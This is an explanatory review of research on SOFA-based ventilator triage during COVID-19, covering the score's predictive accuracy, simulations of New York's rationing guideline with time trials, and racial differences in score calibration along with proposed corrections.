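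Whether a rule should use age is partly a value judgement. Many states removed age after the US health department's Office for Civil Rights issued guidance in 2020. That guidance was not binding, and no court has tested it. Hermsen's team argue that the law allows age as a stand-in for short-term survival. Leaving age out harms younger patients who are refused life support because a score exaggerates their risk.

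### Possible causes

The table puts the results for very sick COVID-19 patients side by side. A dash means that the study did not report the figure.

| Study | Time of scoring | SOFA | SOFA in tiers | Age | SOFA plus age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschke and colleagues | 48 hours before intubation | 0.59 | – | 0.66 | – |
| Jezmir and colleagues | First day in intensive care | 0.64 | 0.61 | – | – |
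| Keller and colleagues | Before intubation | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Sherak and colleagues, intensive care only | First 24 hours in hospital | 0.56 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Hermsen and colleagues, Chicago | 48 hours before life support | 0.61 | 0.57 | – | 0.66 |
| Hermsen and colleagues, St. Louis | 48 hours before life support | 0.54 | 0.51 | – | 0.62 |

**Failure of one organ.** In Raschke's study, 83.5% of the patients had 3 or 4 points for the lungs, and at least 94% had 0 or 1 for each of clotting, circulation and the liver. Scores that are nearly the same for everyone can't help rank patients. The lung scale also doesn't distinguish among patients whose oxygen ratios are below 100. ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* reports a further explanation from Raschke's team, that only three of the six organ scores are associated with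 death from COVID-19. These findings fit the poor result, but Sherak's team couldn't compare COVID-19 with earlier illness organ by organ because it had no organ scores for its COVID-19 patients.

Raschke's team also thought that their patients' scores were too alike, with few of the very low scores that make survival easy to predict. The evidence for this is weaker. The middle half of their patients scored from 4 to 8, a wider range than the 6 to 9 among Sherak's earlier intensive-care patients, for whom SOFA worked fairly well. Scores among Sherak's COVID-19 patients had the same standard deviation as in that earlier group, 2.7 points. In Keller's study, where every patient needed a ventilator, SOFA plus age still reached 0.74. Patients on ventilators did differ in ways that predicted death, and SOFA missed some of those differences.

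Triage teams may have to score patients before intubation, but researchers often test SOFA on the first day in intensive care, when treatment has begun and more organs may have started to fail. Later scores predict better. *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality* reports an AUROC of 0.57 for the first score and 0.77 for the average over the whole stay. But that average includes scores from the days just before death, which a triage team can't wait for. Early scoring also can't fully explain the weak predictions, since Jezmir's patients were scored on the day of intubation and the AUROC was still only 0.64.

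Raschke's team had to exclude 297 of 972 otherwise eligible patients because their records were incomplete. Jezmir's team tested the effect of such gaps by adding back 594 patients and treating each missing value as normal. The AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.61 for ungrouped SOFA and from 0.61 to 0.59 for New York's tiers. These losses are small, but a hospital in a real surge might have many more missing values. Hermsen's team also assigned normal scores to untested organs, reasoning that a busy triage team would do the same.

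Jezmir's patients fell ill in the spring of 2020, before several new therapies became available, while Hermsen's records run to March 2022. Better treatment would lower the AUROC only if it helped some patients much more than others. None of these studies reports SOFA's performance separately for each stage of the pandemic, so the effect of changing treatment on the AUROC remains untested.

Grouping the scores into tiers made every result worse, and in Keller's study it removed most of SOFA's predictive power. In St. Louis, 77% of episodes fell in New York's top tier and fewer than 2% in the bottom one, so two patients picked at random would have been in the same tier about 64% of the time. Jezmir's team lost no predictive power when they grouped the scores into even bands of two or three points. The loss comes from placing the cutoffs at scores that few patients have. New York's planners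 accepted ties on purpose, but they can't have expected the tiers to separate patients so poorly.

### An unfit score or a changed disease

Some of these faults existed before COVID-19. Even in ordinary intensive care, it was wrong to assume that 90% of patients above the cut-off would die, or that a high score meant much the same at any age. Shahpori, Stelfox and Doig (2010), in *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment in pandemic planning*, found that among patients whose initial score was above 11, 37% of those aged 18 to 20 died, compared with 75% of those over 80. Planners could have found both problems in existing hospital records.

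They could not have discovered the reversal between age and SOFA that way. SOFA predicts death reasonably well among intensive-care patients in general. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) updated it as SOFA-2, with new thresholds and modern treatments. In the 3.34 million intensive-care stays between 2014 and 2023 described in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, the original score had an AUROC of 0.77 and the new one 0.79. Later tests have had similar results, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*. So a planner who had checked SOFA carefully in 2019 would probably have moved the cut-off and perhaps added age, but would have kept the score.

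A score built for the new disease might not have solved the problem. NEJM Journal Watch summarized a test of 32 scores on 14,343 COVID-19 patients at 39 hospitals in and around Paris. None was highly accurate, including the 23 designed for COVID-19.

### Studies in which SOFA did well

Other researchers found that SOFA predicted COVID-19 deaths very well. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.883 from Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit, where 111 of the 320 patients studied needed intubation. It argues that COVID-19 also harms circulation, blood clotting and the brain, so a score covering several organs may suit it after all. *The prognostic value of the SOFA score in patients with COVID-19* reports an AUROC of 0.995. Everyone who died in that study had scored at least 5, and 95% of the survivors had scored less.

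Much of the difference probably comes from who was in the studies. The second one also used SOFA to separate severe cases from milder ones, so it included people who were far from needing a ventilator. Such patients have low scores and nearly all live, which makes any measure of severity appear more accurate. Sherak's results show the same effect on a smaller scale, since SOFA's AUROC was 0.679 among everyone admitted with COVID-19 and 0.562 among those in intensive care. A triage team has to choose between patients who all need the ventilator, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. The mix of patients explains the Detroit result less well, because the patients there had severe respiratory distress. Jezmir's team note that AUROCs in studies of SOFA before COVID-19 had also varied widely, from 0.55 to 0.88.

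### Hospitals that were not rationing

None of the hospitals in Jezmir's or Hermsen's study had activated crisis standards of care, so the records show what happened to patients with high scores who got a ventilator. But doctors and families had already decided whom to intubate. If they held back from ventilating patients with several failing organs, the high-scoring patients who were ventilated would have been more likely to survive than their scores suggested, and SOFA would seem worse at predicting death than it is. Decisions to stop treatment could also distort the results for age. Families may choose hospice sooner for a parent of 85 than for a son of 35, and Raschke's and Hermsen's teams both counted hospice as death.

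The studies also don't show how much a ventilator improves each patient's chances, which a triage team needs to know because it determines how many lives the ventilator saves. They predict only who will die despite treatment. Some of Hermsen's patients needed only high levels of oxygen when their episode began, and a few of them might have lived without intensive care. A low predicted death rate doesn't distinguish them from patients who lived only because they received intensive care.

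## Would the rules have saved more lives?

Moving a ventilator from one patient to another saves more lives only if the second patient is more likely to benefit. Transfers can meet this condition even when the score used to choose patients predicts death poorly. If 30% of the patients who lose ventilators would have lived, and 35% of those who gain them do, 100 transfers save five more people. But a score that ranks new arrivals correctly can still lead to transfers that don't save more lives, because New York's guideline has hospitals judge patients already on ventilators mainly by whether their scores have fallen. Researchers have tried to find out whether transfers would save more lives by simulating shortages with the records of patients who did get ventilators.

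### New York City in spring 2020

Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, used records from a hospital system that had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. In their simulation, rationing began on March 31, 2020, when patients needed 250 ventilators, and lasted 15 days. During that time 674 patients were on ventilators, about 85% of them with COVID-19. Each day the program gave ventilators first to patients between checks, then to the others by tier and lottery. They ran it 10,000 times each with New York's guideline and a revised version. Anyone who went without a ventilator died in the simulation.

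Under New York's guideline, about 164 patients (24%) would have lost a ventilator or never received one. In reality, 44.4% of them survived. Of the new patients who would have received the freed ventilators, 34.8% survived.

| Patients | Number | Survived in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Red on arrival | 244 | 40.2% |
| Yellow on arrival | 161 | 31.1% |
| Blue on arrival | 49 | 22.5% |
| Refused a ventilator in the simulation | 10 | 23.1% |
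| Lost a ventilator after a time trial | 154 | 45.8% |
| Received a freed ventilator | 154 | 34.8% |

The tiers put new arrivals in the right order, although only the difference between red and blue was statistically significant. But nearly 95% of the rationing followed a time trial, and the patients who would have lost ventilators that way had survived slightly more often than new patients in the red tier. So reallocating the ventilators would probably not have saved lives, even if every one had gone to a red patient.

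If each of the 164 patients had given up a ventilator to exactly one new patient, who then kept it as long as necessary, about 16 fewer patients would have survived (164 × (0.444 − 0.348)). The one-for-one assumption is slightly off because about 10 of the 164 never had a ventilator to give up. With only 154 transfers, about 71 of the patients who lost ventilators would otherwise have lived, while about 53 of those who gained them would have survived, a net loss of about 18 lives.

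The difference between 44.4% and 34.8% was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06). Repeating the simulation thousands of times shows how much the result depends on chance, but every run used the same patients from one hospital system, so a different group of patients could have given a different result.

Missing tests may also explain part of the result. Walsh and colleagues counted a missing organ score as normal. Nearly a third of the patients who were red on arrival lacked at least three of the six organ scores, and only 20% of these patients survived, about the same rate as in the blue tier. This implies that roughly 49% of the other red patients survived, slightly more than the 45.8% among patients who lost ventilators after a trial. With complete scores, the exchange might have been closer to even.

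### Patients who improved slowly

A time trial only makes sense if patients who will survive start to improve before it ends, and many COVID-19 patients who would survive did not. More than 40% of the patients who lost out in the simulation had been on a ventilator for at least a week and had either a score of 8 to 11 or a lower score that had not improved. About 61% of this group would have survived.

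An earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed*, shows the problem more clearly. It applied the checks to 884 COVID-19 patients without specifying how many ventilators were available, so every patient in the blue tier lost their ventilator. The table shows how many patients in that tier actually survived, grouped by what put them there.

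| Reason for blue tier | Day 2 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 11 | 19% of 110 | 8% of 13 | no patients |
| Score of 8 to 11 | 35% of 204 | 41% of 61 | 14% of 7 |
| Score of 7 or less, but rising or not improving | 48% of 90 | 56% of 88 | 79% of 42 |

Patient B, whose score stayed at 4 because only the lungs had failed, would be in the bottom row on day 5. More than half of such patients survived, yet the guideline gives them the same priority as patients with scores above 11, almost all of whom died. If the hospital needs only some of the blue patients' ventilators, it must choose among those patients by lottery, even when their scores could be used to identify the likely survivors.

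The timing of the checks suited earlier patients better than the COVID-19 patients. Half of the patients in the 2014–15 records that Wunsch and colleagues studied spent less than two days on a ventilator, whereas the median for the COVID-19 patients was 10.2 days. At the 48-hour check, 4.7% of the remaining 2014–15 patients fell into the lowest tier, compared with 59.7% of the COVID-19 patients. At 120 hours, the figures were 28.3% and 71.7%.

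By day 11, the guideline would have taken or withheld ventilators from 742 of the 884 COVID-19 patients, and 280 of those 742 had actually survived. Only 65 of the roughly 360 survivors would have lived under the guideline. Delaying the first check from day 2 to day 5, and the later checks accordingly, raised that number to 97. But a longer trial on a ventilator also keeps new patients waiting, and the simulation leaves out any deaths among them because it has no fixed supply of ventilators.

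New patients are also at a disadvantage because some of them will die in their first few days on a ventilator, while someone who has been on one for a week has already survived that period. A rule that treats lack of improvement as a sign of failure ignores this difference, so it can move a ventilator from a patient who is recovering slowly to one who still faces the risk of an early death.

### Dividing the blue tier

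The revised version in Walsh and colleagues' simulation kept New York's checks but addressed the problem in the table by splitting the blue tier according to patients' current scores. Patients who still scored above 11 after a trial lost their ventilators first, and those whose scores were low but had not improved lost them last.

More patients lost out on a ventilator under the revised version, about 188 instead of 164, but only 25.3% of them, about 47 people, would have survived with one, compared with 73 people under the original. The number who lost out rose because the original often left ventilators with patients who soon died, which freed the ventilators without anyone having to take them away.

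Under the revised guideline, the transfers would have led to about 17 fewer deaths instead of 18 more, if the patients who received ventilators survived as often as under the original. This estimate is rough because the revision would also have changed who received the ventilators. It may also be too favorable, because the researchers tested the revision at the same hospital system where they had found the fault. The revision would still need a trial on other patients, preferably with another disease.

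It would also be hard to carry out. Even under the original guideline, as many as 29 patients lost a ventilator on a single day. A triage committee that looked closely at each case might do better than the score, but it would have to review dozens of patients a day in a hospital already short of staff.

### Results from other hospitals

Records from the Montefiore hospital system in the Bronx are more favorable to New York's guideline. Researchers there applied criteria adapted from it to a random sample of 205 patients who went on ventilators in March and April 2020. Under those criteria, 117 of the patients would have been refused a ventilator or taken off one. Of those 117, 28 (24%) survived, compared with 37 (42%) of the other 88.

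If each of the 117 ventilators had gone instead to one new patient with the sample's average 32% chance of survival, about 37 people would have lived instead of 28. However, the sample can't show whether 117 suitable patients would have been waiting. The guideline also selected more than half of the sample, so unless the shortage was very severe, someone would still have had to choose among those patients.

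In the Bronx simulation by Grand-Clément's team, New York's guideline saved only about two more patients than first come, first served. The evidence from New York City therefore ranges from a modest gain to a modest loss, with little sign of a benefit large enough to justify taking ventilators from so many people.

A French protocol that sorted patients by their medical history and current condition did better. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* applied it to 225 COVID-19 patients from three hospitals, 61 of whom had died by the end of the study. Of the patients with the lowest priority at the protocol's second check, after 7 to 10 days, 50% later died, compared with 15% of the others.

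Following the protocol would have caused 32 extra deaths among the 225. But it would have freed 1,225 days of intensive care, enough to treat 92 more patients, of whom an estimated 60 would have survived. The net gain would have been 28 lives. In a worse shortage, with care only for patients in the top category, the net gain would have been 40. These estimates assume that the new patients would have died without intensive care.

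The later check probably helped, but the French result doesn't prove that timing made the difference, because the French protocol used different criteria from New York's and its patients were much less likely to die. *Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a simulation with patients from Germany's fourth wave, also found that policies based on scores saved more people than lotteries or first come, first served. The best policy used SAPS II, a severity score that includes age. Scores can therefore help decide who should give up a place in intensive care, even though New York's way of using SOFA did badly in one large simulation.

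### Who comes last

New York's guideline and White and Lo's rarely agreed on which patients were least likely to benefit. Wunsch and colleagues found that, of the admissions placed in the lowest tier under at least one of the two guidelines, only 14% were placed there under both. Rules that reliably identified these patients would mostly agree on who they were.

The overlap of 655 admissions was still larger than the roughly 155 expected by chance. But a patient's prospects would have depended heavily on which guideline the hospital chose. Among the patients White and Lo's guideline put last, 56% survived, compared with 39% of those New York's put last. Part of the difference arises because White and Lo were also concerned with long-term survival, so they never meant their lowest tier to contain only the patients most likely to die in the hospital.

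Refusing ventilators to everyone in the lowest tier would also have freed few ventilators. The patients New York's guideline placed in that tier used 10.5% of all ventilator hours, and those White and Lo's placed there used 5%. In a severe shortage, a hospital would soon have to choose among patients in the higher tiers or take ventilators from people already using them.

### Lives saved compared with a lottery

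Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, compared five rules using 3,707 admissions to hospitals around Rochester, New York. About a third of the patients had COVID-19, and 72.6% of all patients survived. For the main result, the researchers drew patients in pairs, gave each pair one ventilator, and assumed the patient without it died. The table gives results per 1,000 patients.

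| Rule | Survivors | More than with a lottery | Extra years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 363 | – | – |
| Maryland: SOFA tiers and severe illnesses | 371 | 8.5 | 423 |
| New York: SOFA tiers | 376 | 13.1 | 409 |
| SOFA without tiers | 380 | 16.6 | 842 |
| Colorado: SOFA, other illnesses and age | 389 | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| Age in ten-year bands | 392 | 29.1 | 3,419 |

The lives saved are measured against a lottery, not against doctors' judgement or what happened in the actual pandemic. A hospital that knew exactly who would survive could have saved only about 100 more people per 1,000 than a lottery when choosing within these pairs. New York's guideline achieved about 13% of that possible gain and the age rule about 29%.

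New York's guideline again left about three quarters of the choices to a lottery, because 86% of the patients had scores of 7 or less. Ranking patients by their exact scores, which New York's planners had rejected, saved three to four more lives per 1,000 patients.

The choice of rule also mattered less when the shortage was mild. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the age rule saved about five more people per 1,000 than a lottery, and about three more than New York's guideline. A hospital in that position might reasonably prefer the rule its staff and the public find easiest to accept.

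Planners often argue about whether to save the most lives or the most years of life. In Rochester, the age rule did best on both measures, but it also produced large differences between racial groups.

Herington and colleagues left out time trials, the later checks in New York's guideline that decide who loses a ventilator. Their result is therefore compatible with an overall loss of life in New York City, because sorting patients on arrival can save a few people while the later checks lead to more deaths than that.

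### What would happen in a real shortage

Real rationing has been too rare to check these results. Walsh and colleagues mention one case of rationing under New York's guideline in New York City during spring 2020. In 2021, Alaska and Idaho activated crisis standards that allowed hospitals to ration ventilators. Alaska's standards used the same SOFA cut-offs as New York's guideline.

Hospitals usually look for more ventilators before they start taking them from patients. Rationing in the New York simulation began at 250 ventilators, only 71.8% of the roughly 350 in use at the real peak, according to Walsh and colleagues' 2026 paper on a new simulation method. France nearly doubled its intensive-care beds, from about 5,400 to 10,700, and moved patients between regions, so its hospitals never used the triage protocol systematically. If transfers or extra equipment can cover a shortage, rationing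 causes avoidable deaths. But Nates and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend for or against transferring intensive-care patients when beds run short.

Doctors and families might also act differently if they knew ventilators were running out. Some families might agree sooner to stop treatment, which would free ventilators without a triage decision. Some doctors might put a patient on a ventilator early to make sure the patient gets one. The simulations can't show these changes because they replay decisions made when everyone who needed a ventilator could have one. Crowded hospitals might have fewer staff per patient, so the patients who gained ventilators might survive less often than the records suggest.

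The result also depends on the assumption that everyone without a ventilator dies. Some patients who lose one after a week may be able to breathe with an oxygen mask or another less intensive treatment. In the New York simulation, about 71 of the patients who lost ventilators after a trial would have survived if they had kept them, and 53 of the new patients who received them survived. If 30% of those 71 lived anyway, the transfers would cause about 49 deaths and prevent 53, provided that every new patient would have died without a ventilator. But if 30% of the 53 could also have lived without one, the transfers would prevent only 37 deaths, fewer than they caused.

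Walsh and colleagues account for this uncertainty in their new method by assuming that some patients who lose ventilators survive. They have used records from 2,365 patients to compare eight approaches, including a lottery and first come, first served, but have not yet published how many people survived under each.

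## Who is misjudged, and can the rule be corrected?

A triage rule can save more lives in total and still treat one group worse than another. Most US research on this compares Black and white patients. People who call SOFA biased usually rely on one of three findings.

Black patients have higher scores, but this alone doesn't show that the score is wrong. They may really be sicker when they reach the hospital, for instance after years of worse medical care. The rule would then predict deaths correctly while passing on an earlier injustice.

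If Black patients die less often than white patients with the same score, that is a prediction error. A rule meant to save the most lives would then give some ventilators to people less likely to survive, so correcting the error could save lives as well as make the rule fairer.

Researchers also ask whether a smaller share of the Black patients who need a ventilator would get one. This could result from higher scores or from points for long-term illness, even if every prediction were correct. Whether it is unjust depends on the cause and on the rule's purpose.

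### Fewer deaths at the same score

*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) covers 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and white patients had almost the same range of scores, with a median of 4 in both groups. New York's cut-offs would therefore have sorted them into tiers at nearly the same rates, even though their death rates differed.

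| New York tier | Share of Black patients | Share of white patients | Deaths, Black patients | Deaths, white patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (0 to 7) | 82.5% | 83.0% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Yellow (8 to 11) | 13.5% | 13.1% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Blue (12 or more) | 4.0% | 3.9% | 47.7% | 50.1% |

Within the same hospital, Black patients' odds of death were 30% lower than white patients' in the red tier and 21% lower in the blue tier. Some difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. Only about a third of the patients were on ventilators, but the result was similar among patients admitted for breathing problems.

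Miller's team then calculated that the cut-off would have to move by 2 points for Black and white patients in the top tier to have equal odds of death. Under New York's rule, that change would have moved 9.0% of Black patients up into the top tier. Under Pennsylvania's rule, which reserves the top tier for scores below 6, it would have moved 15.6%.

The 9.0% may overstate how many Black patients New York's rule misplaces. Moving the cut-off would equalize the average risk within the tier by adding patients who score 8 or 9. But in the yellow tier, which includes those patients, Black patients died slightly more often than white patients, though the difference could be due to chance. Comparing patients within hospitals would probably shift this result somewhat in Black patients' favor, as it did in the other tiers. The evidence of misplacement is stronger for Pennsylvania's cut-off, because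 Black patients scoring 6 to 8 died less often than white patients in that range (10.9% against 12.4%).

Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, found a similar error among 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation based on the observed death rates, the rule wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top tier. According to *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, a plain-language summary from the health-policy institute Penn LDI, these patients made up about 81% of the Black patients in the lower tiers. Together, the two figures imply that about 12% of all Black patients were in the lower tiers. The summary describes the simulation as rudimentary.

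Other severity scores share SOFA's problem. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two other scores predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, with particularly large errors for Black and Hispanic patients. The scores did better among the sickest patients, those with SOFA scores of 12 or more. Miller's team also used one of the study's two databases, so the study's results are not fully independent confirmation.

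### Higher scores among patients with COVID-19

Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021), in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, examined 2,320 patients admitted to the Yale New Haven hospitals between March and August 2020. Within 24 hours, 19.8% of Black patients had reached a SOFA score of 6 or more, compared with 13.5% of white patients and 10.9% of Hispanic patients. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, weight, insurance and long-term illnesses, Black patients' odds of such a score were still 1.49 times those of white patients.

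Tolchin's team suspected that discrimination and distrust had led Black patients to come to the hospital later. They argued that poverty alone would also have raised the scores of patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but those patients' scores were not higher. The team called this explanation tentative because it had no direct data on income.

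In *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, Roy, Showstark and colleagues (2021) studied 2,554 patients from the same health system over nearly the same months. Black patients again had higher scores, but 11.0% of them died, compared with 14.6% of white patients. They concluded that a rule based on SOFA would have denied care to Black patients whose outcomes were similar to those of white patients.

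Age explains much of this. The median age was 62 for Black patients and 75 for white patients. Among patients who scored below 6, Black patients had about half the odds of death, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, language, insurance and other illnesses. Among those who scored 6 or more, there was hardly any difference even before adjustment. Ignoring age still makes the score overestimate risk in triage, but these results suggest adding age to the score as a remedy.

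### Kidney and oxygen measurements

SOFA also misjudges some patients because of how it scores creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Suppose a patient with long-standing kidney disease, whose creatinine is always about 4 mg/dL, comes to the hospital with pneumonia. The other five organ systems add up to 6 points, which would put the patient in New York's red tier. The creatinine adds 3 points, and the total of 9 moves the patient down to yellow. If the kidneys are no worse than last year, the patient's risk of dying from the pneumonia may be hardly any higher than at 6 points. Someone whose creatinine had jumped from 1 to 4 in two days would also get 3 points, although that sudden change is much more alarming.

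This affects Black patients more because a larger share of them have kidney disease (20.4% in Miller's study, compared with 11.9% of white patients). Black patients also tend to have higher creatinine than white patients with the same kidney function. Miller's team found that Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney score, but 9% higher odds than white patients with the same blood-clotting score. Relative to white patients, the kidney score therefore overstated Black patients' risk and the clotting score understated it.

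Oxygen measurements may also bias the score in the opposite direction. When a hospital hasn't tested arterial blood, it can estimate the lung score with a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger. Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) reported in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* that these devices missed low oxygen levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A reading that is too high makes the lungs look healthier than they are, which lowers the SOFA score and raises the patient's priority.

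In Miller's data, the median lung score was 0 for Black patients and 1 for white patients. Oximeter error or different illnesses could have produced that difference. The main result held when the team used only patients with arterial blood tests. If oximeter error lowered Black patients' scores, they would die more often than those scores predict, but studies from before COVID-19 mostly found that they died less often. Oximeter error may therefore offset part of SOFA's overestimate of their risk of death, but not all of it.

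### Why some studies found no difference

Walsh's team simulated New York City and found that the state guideline did not worsen racial disparities. Nearly all the rationing in the simulation followed time trials, which depend heavily on whether a patient's score falls. Points for old kidney damage don't stop the rest of the score from falling, so they may have mattered less than they would in triage on arrival.

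Sherak and colleagues found no significant racial difference in how well SOFA or age predicted COVID-19 deaths. But they measured this mainly with the AUROC, which reflects how well a score ranks patients by risk within each group and so can miss an overestimate of a whole group's risk. In Ashana's study, SOFA ranked Black patients by risk slightly more accurately than it ranked white patients, even though it overestimated deaths among Black patients.

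Sherak's team also compared death rates directly. Whichever cutoff they used, from a score of 3 upward, they found no significant difference between Black and white patients who scored at or above it. That fits Roy's results for high scorers. But Sherak, Tolchin and Roy all studied the same hospitals in the same months, so their papers form one body of evidence about COVID-19.

Two studies from Miami were also fairly reassuring. In one, *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021), medical students scored 1,127 patients daily under a policy that combined SOFA with other illnesses. Black and white patients got similar priority scores. The policy grouped SOFA scores into broad bands and counted only each patient's most serious long-term illness, which may have hidden smaller differences. The study didn't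 compare deaths among Black and white patients with the same priority, so it couldn't have found the kind of error seen in Miller's data, where the tiers also held similar shares of each group.

The later study, *Predictive Value of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score across Patients* (Gershengorn, Patel and colleagues, 2022), did examine deaths, in 20,045 hospital admissions. SOFA was well calibrated for every racial and ethnic group among patients with COVID-19, but poorly calibrated for most groups among other patients. It ranked patients about equally well across groups overall, but not among the 629 who went on ventilators, the patients a ventilator rule has to rank. Among them, its AUROC was 0.87 for non-Hispanic white patients and 0.72 for non-Hispanic Black patients.

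A hospital network around Boston had the opposite pattern, with unequal priority but no clear prediction error. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, used scores that nurses had collected in spring 2020 in case rationing began. The Massachusetts rule, which combined SOFA with either other illnesses or life expectancy, put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority tier, compared with 8.1% of everyone else. The score predicted deaths about equally well for Black and white patients.

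Only 79 of the 498 patients in Boston were Black, so the difference in the lowest tier comes to about six people. Black patients were much more likely to have COVID-19 (72%, compared with 32% of white patients). Priority did not differ significantly by race among patients with COVID-19 or among those without it, although a real difference would have been harder to detect in these smaller groups.

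The table compares Black patients with white patients, except in Boston, where it compares them with all other patients. A dash means the study did not make the comparison.

| Study | Patients | Higher SOFA scores | Fewer deaths at the same score | Lower priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Intensive care, 2014–15 | No | Yes, in the top and bottom tiers | Hardly |
| Ashana and colleagues | Sepsis or respiratory failure | – | Yes | – |
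| Tolchin and colleagues | COVID-19, Yale | Yes | – | Yes, with a cut-off of 6 |
| Roy and colleagues | COVID-19, Yale | Yes | Only at low scores, before allowing for age | – |
| Sherak and colleagues | COVID-19, Yale | – | No, from 3 points up | – |
| Gershengorn and colleagues, 2021 | COVID-19 and others, Miami | No | – | No |
| Riviello and colleagues | Intensive care, Boston, 2020 | No clear difference | No clear difference | Yes |

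The clearest evidence of a prediction error comes from large groups of patients studied before COVID-19, and much of it concerns low and moderate scores. The COVID-19 studies are smaller, and each covers a single health system. They could have missed an error of that size, or the new disease could have changed the error.

### Equal accuracy or equal shares

Even a score that predicts correctly for everyone can give two groups different shares of the ventilators. Suppose 100 patients from Group X and 100 from Group Y need ventilators, the hospital has 120, and anyone who doesn't get one dies. The score correctly sorts patients into low-risk patients, 20% of whom die even on a ventilator, and high-risk patients, 60% of whom do. Group X has 70 low-risk patients and Group Y has only 50, perhaps because Group Y's members had worse medical care before they fell ill.

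| | Low-risk patients first | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilators for Group X | 70 | 60 |
| Ventilators for Group Y | 50 | 60 |
| Survivors in Group X | 56 | 48 |
| Survivors in Group Y | 40 | 44 |
| All survivors | 96 | 92 |

The score is calibrated in both groups, yet 70% of Group X and 50% of Group Y get a ventilator. To equalize these shares, the hospital has to give 10 ventilators to high-risk patients in Group Y instead of low-risk patients in Group X. This change means that four more people survive in Group Y and eight fewer survive in Group X.

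The groups also differ in how often the rule turns away someone who would have lived. If low-risk patients go first, 82% of the Group X patients who could survive on a ventilator get one, compared with 67% in Group Y. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general result of this kind in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score that is calibrated in two groups with different death rates can't also have the same average for survivors in both groups and the same average for those who die in both, unless it predicts perfectly.

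Perfect prediction would remove that conflict, but the shares could still differ, because 68 people in Group X could survive on a ventilator and only 60 in Group Y. Riviello and colleagues make the same point about Massachusetts. If racism has made Black patients sicker, a rule that puts the less sick first can widen the gap even when it estimates everyone's chances correctly.

The conflict between equalizing groups' shares and saving lives can be small in practice. In the simulation by Li's team, a penalty for unequal shares brought racial groups' shares closer together without lowering survival. When a score overestimates one group's risk, correcting it can both raise that group's share and save more lives.

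### Testing the corrections

The simplest proposal is to drop creatinine from the score. In Ashana and colleagues' study, this reduced the racial error in SOFA's predictions, but it would also hide sudden kidney failure, which is a real sign of danger. A rule could instead count only the rise above a patient's usual creatinine, but a hospital can't calculate that rise without an earlier blood test, which people without a regular doctor would be most likely to lack.

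Replacing SOFA with LAPS2, as the University of Pittsburgh's 2021 policy suggests, would help somewhat. LAPS2 ranked the patients in Ashana's study better than SOFA did (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.68) and was better calibrated. It still overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients.

Adding age to SOFA should help, since Black patients in intensive care tend to be younger. Hermsen and colleagues compared actual death rates in their two groups of hospitals with the rates predicted by SOFA alone and by SOFA plus age.

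| Patients | Observed deaths | Predicted by SOFA | Predicted by SOFA plus age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, St. Louis | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| White, St. Louis | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black, Chicago | 20.5% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| White, Chicago | 25.9% | 22.9% | 24.6% |

For Black patients in St. Louis, adding age reduced the overestimate only from 1.6 percentage points to 1.4. The improvement in Chicago was larger, from 3.1 points to 2.2, but the researchers had built the score there. White patients died more often than Black patients in both cities, by 2.5 points in St. Louis and 5.4 in Chicago. SOFA alone predicted almost no difference in St. Louis and slightly higher mortality for Black patients in Chicago. With age added, the score predicted about a third of the actual difference in each city. Age is worth adding because it makes the score much better at predicting survival overall,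 but most of the racial error remains.

Adding long-term illnesses to a triage rule can worsen racial disparities. Jezmir and colleagues found that doing so modestly improved predictions, but the resulting rule predicted somewhat less well for Black patients than for white patients. When Miller's team added such illnesses to Pennsylvania's tiers, the change lowered priority for 9.6% of Black patients and 6.8% of white patients, but in Miami it lowered priority for 16% of each group.

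A hospital could also set different cut-offs by race, using the 2 points that Miller's team calculated. Hermsen's team rejects adding race to a score for practical, political and legal reasons, and argues for fixing the underlying predictions instead. Race would also be a crude correction for kidney disease, because it would give extra priority to Black patients with healthy kidneys and none to white patients whose old kidney damage had raised their scores.

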